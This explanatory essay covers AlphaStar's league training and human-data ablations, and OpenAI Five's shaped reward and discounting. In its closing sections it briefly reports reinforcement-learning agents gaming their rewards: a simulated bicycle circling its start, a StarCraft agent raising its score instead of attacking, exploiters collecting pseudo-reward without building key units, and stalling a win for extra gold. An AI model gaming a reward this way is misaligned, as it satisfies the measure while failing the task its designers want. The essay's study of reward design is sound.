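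The runs also used only one map, Kairos Junction, and one matchup, Protoss against Protoss. They left out the league's exploiters, which were trained to search for weaknesses. Each rating comes from 11,000 games, which is plenty to measure a particular agent but does not show how much the result would change if the team repeated the training.

The choice of test opponents probably also helped agents that learned with z. Some opponents were early agents from the full league, which, according to DeepMind (2019), started only with agents trained by imitation. Others were validation agents that used z to follow hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with defensive cannons or an early move to flying units. All of these opponents therefore relied heavily on human data, and an agent that learned with z would have practised against similar strategies.

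This could exaggerate some of the gaps, but it can't explain the score of 149, because the very easy bot did not learn from replays either and did much better. The agent with no human data was bad at StarCraft, not just playing an unfamiliar version of it well.

The test's bias towards human strategies is also justified because DeepMind wanted an agent that could beat people. Choi notes that strategies an agent develops without any contact with humans may be irrelevant when it plays against people. Human data may have helped partly by preparing AlphaStar for human opponents, rather than by making it better at StarCraft in general.

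The team added the ingredients in one order, and another order could give different numbers, so the gains in the table don't measure each ingredient's share of the credit. With a KL penalty, even a network that started from random weights might learn human play, since matching the supervised policy is itself a form of imitation. The starting weights would then seem much less important. It is equally unclear how much z would help without a KL penalty.

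### Learning StarCraft II without replays

DeepMind had tried reinforcement learning on the full game before AlphaStar. The baseline agents in *StarCraft II* could not learn to beat the easiest built-in opponent. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that DeepMind's A3C baseline, an actor-critic method, did not win a single game. These failures are consistent with the ablation, though the 2017 agents were far simpler than AlphaStar.

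People can give a program human knowledge through hand-written high-level actions or rules as well as through replays. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used this approach in the TStarBots, which beat built-in opponents that cheat before AlphaStar's final results. An agent that chooses between ready-made actions has far fewer decisions to get right, which makes exploration easier, but people have already worked out much of how to play.

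Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), also at Tencent, then tried to reproduce AlphaStar's method with much less computing power. Their program, *TStarBot-X*, played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. It trained on 288 graphics processors, while AlphaStar used 3,072 cores of Google's specialised AI chips. It began by imitating 309,571 replays, and its loss closely followed AlphaStar's:

$$L = L_{\text{V-trace}} + L_{\text{UPGO}} + L_{\text{entropy}} + L_{\text{distill}}$$

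The last term was the pull towards the supervised policy, which applied only in the first four minutes of each game.

Human data did not solve the exploration problem here. The agents got stronger, but within five days of training their league had narrowed to a very limited range of strategies. Varying z also affected the main agent less and less as training continued, so the team could no longer rely on it to produce different strategies.

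Han and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Hydralisks, which work well against Mutalisks, a Zerg flying unit. To make Hydralisks, a player needs a building called a Hydralisk Den, which requires upgrading the main base to a Lair. A human can learn this by reading the game's instructions and trying it a few times, but a reinforcement learning agent may make the crucial decision to upgrade once among thousands of steps, so it needs a vast number of games to connect the upgrade with a later win.

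The team wrote rules by hand that specified the right response in certain critical situations, such as spotting enemy aircraft, and added an extra KL term that pulled the policy towards that response. They also trained opponents that specialised in particular units or strategies from the replays.

The finished program beat two Master-level players 5–0 and 4–1, although neither player specialised in Zerg and the program had no camera restriction. It reached this level with about a tenth as many processors as AlphaStar by using more human guidance.

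## What did a population of opponents add to plain self-play?

AlphaStar learned strategies from human replays, and training then kept the ones that won. Which strategies won depended on the opponent. In plain self-play, the opponent is always a copy of the agent, so the agent can keep beating its latest opponent without improving overall. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar against a league of opponents.

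### How self-play can go in circles

Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors and trains against a copy of itself. Paper always beats rock, so training moves the agent to paper. The next copy also plays paper, so the agent moves to scissors, and after that back to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before it, which looks like rapid progress, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

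Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the problem to an assumption behind self-play, which is that an agent that beats the latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. They write $\phi(v, w)$ for how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$, with positive numbers for a win. The assumption holds in a transitive game, where each agent has a rating $f$ and only the difference matters:

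$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly cancel its losses to others. StarCraft seems to have plenty of both parts. Better control of units helps against almost anyone, but armies of different units can beat each other in a circle, which DeepMind illustrates with Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals.

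Fictitious self-play, an older remedy, trains the agent against all its past versions equally often instead of only the latest one. If one past version plays rock and another plays paper, the best reply is paper, because it beats rock and draws with itself, while scissors loses to rock and beats paper. Scissors becomes an equally good reply only after a second version that plays paper is added.

The newest version still switches moves, but it keeps each one for longer and longer, and the mix of moves across all versions gets closer to equal parts rock, paper and scissors. That mix is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can beat it on average. Vinyals and colleagues note that fictitious self-play converges to such an equilibrium in two-player games of this kind.

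However, the guarantee applies to the mixture of all past versions, not the latest one alone. It also assumes that each new version is the best possible reply, which reinforcement learning can only approximate. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents.

### Choosing the opponents that matter

One weakness of fictitious self-play is that it wastes games. After weeks of training, an agent beats most of its early versions nearly every time and learns little from doing so again. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks opponents according to how often the agent beats them. The probability that agent $A$ plays a frozen opponent $B$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ is

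$$P(B) = \frac{f\bigl(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B]\bigr)}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f\bigl(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C]\bigr)}$$

The team used two versions of the weighting function $f$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against the opponent:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad\qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$$

The first favours opponents that the agent usually loses to, and a larger $p$ makes this preference stronger. The second favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. Suppose there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With $p = 2$, the first weighting gives them scores of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, and the second gives them 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. Dividing each score by the total gives the share of games:

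| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Fictitious self-play | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The difference is larger in a big league. For example, an agent might have 900 opponents, beating 899 of them in 90% of games and losing to the last one in 90% of games. With equal shares, it would meet that last opponent in about one game in 900 and could do very well on average without ever learning to beat it. With $(1-x)^2$, it would meet that opponent in about one game in 12. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as approximating the aim of doing as well as possible against the hardest opponent instead of the average one.

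AlphaStar's training used $f_{\text{hard}}$ by default. With $f_{\text{hard}}$, an agent can spend most of its games losing to far stronger opponents, which also teaches it little, so training switched to $f_{\text{var}}$ for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

### Who played whom in the league

Twelve agents trained at the same time. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, and all twelve began as copies of the supervised policy. From time to time, the training software saved a frozen copy of an agent, which stayed in the league as a possible opponent. By the end of the 44 days, there were almost 900 frozen copies.

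| Agent | Opponents | When training saves a frozen copy | Reset to the supervised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play; 50% all frozen copies, prioritised; 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past copies if it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
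| League exploiter | All frozen copies, prioritised | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

Two billion steps take around 11 hours.

The main agents were the ones DeepMind tested against people. In self-play, they faced the current main agents of all three races. They played 15% of their games against earlier main-agent copies they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. When there were no such opponents, they used those games for self-play.

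A main exploiter only had to beat the current main agents, so it could use a strategy that would fail against other opponents. If it was winning less than 20% of the time, half its games were against past copies of the main agents, chosen with the $x(1-x)$ weighting, so that it had opponents it could sometimes beat. Once it had succeeded or run out of time, the software saved a copy of it and reset it to the supervised policy, so the next attempt started from a range of human strategies rather than from the strategy it had just learned.

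League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. No main exploiter trained against them, so their own strategies could have obvious weaknesses.

The exploiters' purpose was to expose the main agent's flaws, but their main reward was still for winning. They had no separate reward for being useful training partners, and became useful because of which opponents they had to beat. DeepMind's summary of the idea, "playing to win is insufficient", describes the exploiters' purpose well but is misleading about their reward.

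Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent types differ only in their opponents, their saving rules and their chance of a reset. The types also seem to have differed in whether they trained with the statistic z. Vinyals and colleagues describe only the main agents as receiving pseudo-rewards for following z, and *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also describes AlphaStar's exploiters as training without it.

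### The earlier league varied the reward as well

The version of AlphaStar that beat Wünsch and Komincz in December 2018 was trained in a different kind of league, where, according to DeepMind, each agent had its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, and another might have to beat a range of rivals while building more of a certain unit. The objectives changed during training, and new agents branched off from existing ones.

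This matters when people use those matches as evidence of what a reward for winning produces. An agent that built an unusual number of one unit may have done so because that was the best way to win, or because it was rewarded for building that unit. In the later league, every agent had the same win reward, and variety came from the opponents, the resets and the human data.

DeepMind chose the agents for the 2018 matches by sampling from the Nash equilibrium of the league, without picking the same agent twice. A professional who adapted to one agent's style would therefore have met a different agent in the next game. The 2019 version, by contrast, had one network for each race, so no other agent could make up for that network's weaknesses.

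### What past opponents and exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested different ways of choosing opponents, using the same simplified runs of ten billion steps as in their human-data experiments. The first comparison used only main agents. Besides Elo, the team measured forgetting by taking each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions and averaging this over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against its own past |
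|---|---:|---:|
| Past versions, all equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play did very well by Elo, finishing only 21 points behind the mixed method. With that gap, the better agent would win about 52% of games, and the difference could easily be chance. But plain self-play's lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, so typically at least one older version beat it more often than not. This weakness may not show in a single rating, because an agent can lose to one old version and still do well against the test opponents as a group.

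Training only against past versions prevented most of the forgetting but was slow. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that weak opponents are a problem because when one side is much stronger, a small improvement hardly changes the result, which leaves the agent almost nothing to learn from. An agent that plays its current self always has an evenly matched opponent. Vinyals and colleagues needed self-play for the agent to learn quickly and games against past opponents for it to keep what it had learned.

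The second comparison added the exploiters:

| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 Elo points corresponds to winning 67% of games against the agent trained without exploiters under one of the paper's two rating formulas, and 76% under the other.

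Relative population performance measures how often one league beats another when each side chooses its agents as well as possible without seeing the other's choice. For example, if one league contains rock, paper and scissors and the other only rock and paper, the first should play paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. It will then win 67% of the time, counting a draw as half a win. Scissors is no better than rock or paper, but including it makes a league harder to exploit. The opposing league is not identified in the published figure, so the order of the three scores matters more than their exact size.

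The exploiters clearly helped in this experiment, but the Elo ratings may overstate how much. The test opponents included the first 20 Protoss league exploiters from the full league. An agent that had practised against league exploiters may have been better prepared for them in particular, which could account for some of the last 131 points.

Exploiters also used most of the full league's training hardware, since they made up nine of the twelve learning agents and each had as much hardware as a main agent. If the limit of ten billion steps applied to each agent separately, the leagues with exploiters used more computing power in total, and the experiment doesn't show how much the main agent would have improved if it had been given that extra power instead. The runs were also short enough that some main exploiters may have finished only two attempts, because each can train for up to four billion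 steps before it is reset.

All these runs used the full set of AlphaStar's human data, and the agent rated 1,540 is also the top agent in the human-data experiment. Nobody has shown what the exploiters would have added to an agent that started from random weights.

### Did the league escape the cycles?

Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles in the finished league. They counted three players as a cycle if each beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter, and only around 200 among main agents alone.

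Exploiters outnumbered main agents, so the raw counts of cycles exaggerate the difference. Each main agent saved a copy about every 11 hours for 44 days, so roughly 285 of the 900 or so players were copies of main agents. If the counts cover all three races, about one in 40 of the possible trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, which is still nearly 500 times the rate of about one in 19,000 for trios of only main agents.

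The main agents therefore improved fairly steadily, with newer copies consistently beating older ones. The Nash equilibrium of the league also put most of its weight on recent players. One player created on day 20 was part of the equilibrium at first but had dropped out five days later, because newer players completely outclassed it.

This does not mean that StarCraft has few cycles among strong players. Each main agent trained to beat its predecessors, so we would expect it to lose to them rarely. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) analysed the results of games between AlphaStar's 900 players and warn that these results reveal the structure of the league rather than of StarCraft II. The earliest players look designed to lose because every later player trained to beat them, while they never trained against later players.

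The main exploiters also got worse over time. Meanwhile, the main agents beat more and more of the 17 agents that followed hand-picked strategies and took no part in the league. Vinyals and colleagues take both results as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. The second result is good evidence of this, at least for strategies similar to those the 17 agents used.

A main exploiter could fail to beat the main agents because they had no weakness left or because it didn't have time to find one. It had at most about 22 hours to get from the supervised policy to a winning strategy, while the main agents had trained for weeks by the end. Huang and colleagues, at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent or the league. They suspect that searching the whole range of strategies from scratch becomes too difficult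 once the opponents are strong. If so, the exploiters' failure is only weak evidence that the main agent was robust.

### OpenAI Five's pool of past versions

OpenAI Five, which had no exploiters or resets, played its latest version in 80% of its games and a past version in the other 20%. Berner and colleagues included the past versions to avoid what they call strategy collapse, where an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle anything else.

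Each of the $N$ past versions had a quality score $q_i$. The probability of choosing version $i$ was

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

Every ten training iterations, the software added the current version to the pool and gave it the highest score of any version already there. If the current agent lost to a past version, nothing changed. If it won, that version's score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

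The learning rate $\eta$ was 0.01. In a pool of 100 versions, one that is chosen for 1% of these games loses 0.01 from its score with each defeat, which makes it about 1% less likely to be chosen relative to the others. A version chosen for only 0.1% of them loses 0.1, which makes it about 10% less likely.

Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often each version plays. If the current agent beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$, the average change in its score per game against the pool is

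$$p_i \times w_i \times \left(-\frac{\eta}{N p_i}\right) = -\frac{\eta\, w_i}{N}$$

The $p_i$ cancels, so a version's score doesn't fall faster just because the software picks it more often. The software gradually stops picking easy opponents and keeps picking those that are still hard to beat.

OpenAI's pool and AlphaStar's prioritised self-play both favoured difficult opponents, but they would respond differently if an agent forgot how to beat an old one. AlphaStar's software kept re-estimating win rates, so an old player that started winning again would quickly get more games. In OpenAI's pool a version's score could never rise, so an old version that became difficult again could only regain its share of games slowly, as the scores of other versions fell.

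Early in training, nearly all the past versions chosen as opponents were recent. Later, the opponents came from a much wider range of versions, which Berner and colleagues take as a sign that progress had slowed. They did not publish an experiment that varied the 80/20 split, so it is unclear how much the past versions helped. DeepMind's results suggest that playing past versions would do more to prevent forgetting than to raise the average rating, but those results came from another game and from training that used human data.

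### The same reward can favour different behaviour

A league leaves the reward for winning alone and changes which behaviour earns it. An agent's average reward depends on a probability distribution $\sigma$ over opponents:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_B \sigma(B)\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r \mid \pi \text{ plays } B \,\bigr]$$

As before, $r$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Changing $\sigma$ can change the best policy even though $r$ stays the same. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point by treating each opponent as a separate objective.

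Suppose an agent can choose between two openings. The greedy one invests in the economy and wins 60% of games against ordinary opponents, but only 10% against an early rush. The cautious one builds defences first and wins 50% against ordinary opponents and 60% against the rush. If 2% of opponents rush, the greedy opening wins 59% of games and the cautious one 50%, so training favours the greedy opening. If 30% rush, the greedy opening wins 45% and the cautious one 53%, so training favours the cautious opening. The two win equally often when one in six opponents rushes.

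An exploiter can cause this kind of shift. It discovers the rush, the software saves a copy of the exploiter, and the main agent starts losing to that copy. Prioritised self-play then gives the main agent more games against the rush, until early defences are worth building. The reward for winning is part of why AlphaStar builds those defences, but the most informative part of the explanation is that it repeatedly faced an opponent that rushed.

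Something similar seems to have happened in the earlier league, which produced the agents for the December 2018 matches. DeepMind reports that its agents at first favoured risky early attacks with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. As training went on, they dropped these attacks for approaches such as building extra workers to strengthen their economy. The attacks presumably stopped working once opponents had learned to defend against them. But some of those agents also had individual objectives, so the change may not be due to the opponents alone.

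In the 2019 league, the main agents and exploiters started from the same policy and had the same reward for winning, yet the exploiters tried different combinations of units much more quickly. Their opponents were probably one reason, but their resets and lack of z rewards could also have contributed.

Calling AlphaStar a reward maximiser is therefore incomplete even as a description of its training, because it leaves out the opponents. Training selected the main agents for winning against a particular population, so a strategy that no member of that population used had no direct influence on them. This matters when people deliberately look for such strategies.

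### How large does the population have to be?

Czarnecki and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AlphaStar, tried to explain why populations help in some games. They propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. In their account, the top is widest in the middle because there are a huge number of ways to be mediocre but few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone.

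Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Suppose two players can each send $n$ bits of information through harmless moves before either has lost the chance to win. Each could use those bits to send an identity number, look up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of $2^n$ strategies. They estimate that $n$ is at least 36,000 for ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota. No sensible player would use these strategies, but the proof shows that an agent can't feasibly learn its way through every cycle one by one.

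"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" derives how large a population needs to be in a simplified game, where strategies form layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Training keeps the population at a fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats all the current members. Above the largest layer, progress is guaranteed if the population has at least as many members as there are strategies in the lowest layer it occupies. A smaller population can get stuck cycling within a layer.

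To test this, researchers collected large sets of strategies for several games, including Connect Four and small versions of Go, and simulated learning with different population sizes. Small populations cycled through strategies, but above a critical size, nearly all runs reached the strongest one. No population was large enough in an artificial game consisting only of cycles, while a single agent was enough in a purely transitive game.

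Under this theory, an agent that begins by imitating good human players starts high on the spinning top, where the top is narrower, so it needs fewer opponents to keep improving. That fits DeepMind's finding that plain self-play reached a high Elo when it had human data. The theory also implies that human data and a population of opponents can partly replace each other, but neither team tested this directly.

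OpenAI Five is harder to explain. It started from random weights, so it should have passed through the intermediate skill levels where cycles are a serious problem, and it had only a simple pool of past versions. Perhaps its shaped reward helped it through these levels by favouring generally useful things like gold and experience. The restricted pool of heroes may also have made the game less cyclic, or OpenAI Five may have kept weaknesses that exploiters would have found.

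Another theoretical result seems at first to contradict AlphaStar's method. Balduzzi and colleagues compared ways of training a population on two games about dividing limited resources, in which strategies beat one another in cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly spreads ten coins over three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. Their best method trained each strong agent only against opponents it already beat or tied with. Training agents against opponents they lost to made the population less varied, just as a rock player who practises against paper becomes more like the scissors player.

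AlphaStar's main agents did the opposite and concentrated on their hardest opponents. But Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a varied population, whereas DeepMind wanted one agent per race with as few weaknesses as possible. Much of the variety in AlphaStar's league came from the exploiters, which could specialise because the software kept resetting them.

In the same experiments, self-play produced the weakest final agent. But when Balduzzi and colleagues evaluated all the agents it had produced as a population, self-play slightly outperformed fictitious self-play in Colonel Blotto. Some of self-play's apparent weakness therefore comes from discarding every agent except the latest.

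### Later leagues

Han and colleagues first built their smaller StarCraft league with AlphaStar's three agent types: one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The league generated games at about one seventy-third of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. Exploiters evidently don't guarantee variety, since they can only expose weaknesses they find.

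The team then used replays to train specialist opponents, a new kind of exploiter that started from a fine-tuned copy of the supervised policy. Other new exploiters continued training from old exploiters instead of starting again. The league's agents then built a much wider range of units.

Researchers have also used leagues in other games. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes one for simulated football in which each new exploiter trains only against the latest main agent. The exploiters can receive separate rewards for attack and defence, which brings back some of the individual objectives of DeepMind's first league. Researchers still often complain about how much computing power and data leagues need. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that having three types of agent greatly increases the computing power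 required, and *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) keeps the league structure but aims to train exploiters on less data.

Huang and colleagues addressed the failing exploiters by guiding their search. Their program, ROA-Star, kept AlphaStar's original exploiters and added two kinds that follow a statistic z from human games. One kind starts from the latest main agent and uses a z with which the main agent already wins often. It trains on that single strategy until its next reset, to find weaknesses in how the main agent fights its battles. The other kind starts from the supervised policy and uses a z that the main agent follows poorly, to find strategies that the league has neglected.

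AlphaStar's pseudo-reward worked poorly for the second kind, because an agent could collect most of the reward by building the common units listed in z while leaving out the crucial ones that made the strategy work. Huang and colleagues changed the reward to count correct items only up to the first mistake, and added a loss term that pushed the agent towards the item it had missed.

They also trained the agents to predict what the opponent was doing out of sight, and rewarded them for scouting that improved the prediction. Each learning agent used 64 graphics processors and 2,400 simultaneous games, compared with 256 cores of Google's AI chips and 16,000 games for AlphaStar. In Protoss against Protoss, the finished program won 35 games and lost 30 against four professionals, three of whom played 20 games each and so had time to adapt. Those matches tested the complete system, so they don't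 separate the effect of the new exploiters from that of better scouting.

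## What was OpenAI Five rewarded for?

OpenAI Five had no human replays to imitate and no exploiters to practise against, but its reward was much more detailed than AlphaStar's. Berner and colleagues wanted the policy most likely to beat professional players, and they trained it on a reward with about twenty items, only one of which was winning. The rest were mostly things that Dota players generally agree are good or bad.

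The extra rewards made it easier to tell which decisions had helped. If a hero receives a reward within seconds of killing a creep, only a few decisions could have led to the reward.

### The reward table

These were the main items:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---:|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
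| Taking the ancient from full health to none | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | That hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | That hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | That hero |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Killing a creep | −0.16 | That hero |

Experience raises a hero's level, and destroying a barracks makes the attackers' creeps stronger. A team gets the Aegis, an item that brings a hero back to life, by killing a powerful neutral monster called Roshan. The reward function also penalized heroes for leaving their assigned part of the map.

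Kills carry a negative reward because they also bring gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and the team thought the total was too high. Suppose a hero gets 300 gold and 200 experience for killing an enemy hero. The gold is worth 1.8 and the experience 0.4, and the correction subtracts 0.6. The total is 1.6, so the kill is still well worth making. For a creep, the correction brings the total down to about 0.4.

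For buildings, two-thirds of the reward came gradually as the building lost health, and the rest when it fell. Health itself followed a curve. A hero with a fraction $x$ of its full health had a health value of

$$x + 1 - (1-x)^4$$

and the reward was the change in this value. Losing the first tenth of a full health bar costs 0.10, while losing the last tenth costs 0.44. The team wrote this formula at the start of the project and never tuned it.

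### Why OpenAI subtracted the enemy's reward

Most of the items in the table are available to both teams at once. Two teams that left each other alone and collected gold for an hour could both score very well. To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's own reward:

$$r_i' = r_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{enemy team}} r_j$$

If every hero on the map gains 1,000 gold, each one earns a reward of 6 and then loses 6. The rewards of all ten heroes always add up to zero, so one team can gain only at the other's expense. OpenAI (2018), describing an early version of the system, says this is meant to stop the agents from finding "positive-sum situations".

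The subtraction also adds incentives that are not in the table. The table has no penalty for losing, but each losing hero gets −5 because every winner gets 5. When a hero dies, its −1 becomes a reward of 0.2 for each of the five enemy heroes.

StarCraft II has a similar running score, which rises when a player mines resources and falls when they lose units or buildings. That score is not zero-sum, and the *StarCraft II* paper calls the result of the game "the real reward that we care about".

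### Rewards shrank as the game went on

Heroes become much stronger during a game of Dota. A hero that struggles to kill one creep at the start may later kill a whole group with a single ability, so the last part of a game produces far more gold, experience and kills than the first. Berner and colleagues found that without a correction, training concentrated on the late game and neglected the opening. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

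$$0.6^{\,t/10}$$

where $t$ is the number of minutes since the game began. The table below gives the results for a single hero, before any sharing within the team or subtraction of the enemy's reward.

| Event | At the start | At 20 minutes | At 40 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| Dying | −1 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Winning | 5 | 5 | 5 |

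At the start of a game, a hero earned as much reward for gaining 833 gold as for winning. By 40 minutes, it took about 6,400 gold to match the win, because a time factor shrank the reward for gold. The factor was meant to balance the stages of the game, but it also made winning more important relative to everything else as the game went on.

A win is worth more relative to gold when rewards are added up across the team. All five heroes receive the reward for a win, for a total of 25, while the reward for gold goes to one hero.

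### How far ahead the reward reached

Unlike AlphaStar's training, OpenAI Five's discounted later rewards. It multiplied a reward that came $n$ steps after a decision by $\gamma^n$. Berner and colleagues convert $\gamma$ into a horizon:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $T$ is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With $\gamma$ at about 0.9993, the horizon $H$ is 180 seconds. A reward that arrives after $s$ seconds keeps roughly $e^{-s/H}$ of its value, so a reward 180 seconds away keeps about 37%.

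This discount applied to the reward for winning, although the factor of $0.6^{t/10}$ did not. How much a win counted toward earlier decisions therefore depended on the horizon, which OpenAI raised from 60 to 840 seconds during training. The next table also includes Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch over two months in the final version of the training environment.

| Agent | Horizon | Weight of the win 5 minutes before the end | Weight of the win 35 minutes before the end |
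|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Five, early in training | 60 seconds | 0.007 | Practically 0 |
| Rerun, early in training | 180 seconds | 0.19 | 0.00001 |
| Rerun, late in training | 360 seconds | 0.43 | 0.003 |
| OpenAI Five, late in training | 840 seconds | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| AlphaStar | No discount | 1 | 1 |

Five minutes into a 40-minute game, with a horizon of 180 seconds, the eventual win adds the equivalent of about 0.01 gold to the value of a decision. With a horizon of 840 seconds, it adds the equivalent of 88 gold. The value function can't correct for this discounting, because it learns to predict the discounted reward.

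So winning had almost no direct influence on how the early agents played their openings. They learned these from the rewards for gold, experience, health and so on, which worked because OpenAI had chosen to reward things that tend to lead to a win. Rerun, for example, never had a horizon above 360 seconds, yet it beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

Vinyals and colleagues left out the discount "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". This makes the training signal noisier, which AlphaStar could perhaps tolerate because it had already learned reasonable openings from people.

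OpenAI Five's horizons were very long by the standards of the time. A discount can be expressed as a half-life, the delay after which a reward counts for half. In the paper that introduced PPO, the longest half-life was half a second. OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes in the version described in the 2018 post. According to the post, researchers, including the team, had generally expected such long delays to require fundamentally new methods.

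### Can extra rewards change the best strategy?

Adding rewards to speed up learning is risky, because the agent may find a way to collect them without doing the task. For example, in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

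Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward avoids this problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof. The designer gives every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

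$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The bicycle now loses as much reward by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding towards it, so riding in circles earns no net reward.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over a game of $N$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the potential is zero when the game is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and nothing the agent does can change its starting state. The same holds from any later state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards, its new value is

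$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The extra reward lowers the value of every action in that state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

This kind of reward can still make learning much faster without changing what counts as success. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as using the potential as the agent's first guess at how good each state is.

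### Why the guarantee does not cover OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues say they modelled their reward loosely on this method, but that its guarantees do not apply. They don't explain why, but the reward for gold is a clear example. Suppose the potential were 0.006 times all the gold a hero had collected so far. Gaining 1,000 gold would then earn the agent about 6, but it would lose that 6 by the end of the game, when the potential returns to zero. Gold would be worth collecting only if it helped the team win. OpenAI Five kept its reward for collecting gold, even after spending or losing the gold.

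The reward for health is closer to a potential, since a hero loses reward when it takes damage and gains reward when it heals. The 1999 proof also covers only a single agent, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out, so it would need to be extended to cover a game between two teams.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has, like OpenAI Five, used simpler extra rewards that lack the guarantee.

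OpenAI Five's reward could sometimes favour a worse way of playing. Subtracting the enemy's reward stops two teams from farming peacefully, but a team that is far ahead can still earn more reward by delaying the win. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a team that could win at minute 20 but waits another minute lowers the value of the win from 5 to 4.66. If its heroes each gain on average about 160 gold more than the enemy's heroes during that minute, waiting earns more reward than winning immediately. By minute 40, the difference would have to be about 440 gold, because gold is worth less by then. These figures leave out experience and the risk that the enemy recovers.

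OpenAI Five did not obviously stall like this, and it finished its second game against OG in 21 minutes. But something similar happened in StarCraft II when researchers used the game's running score as a reward. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* reports that an agent trying to raise its score could neglect to attack the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win.

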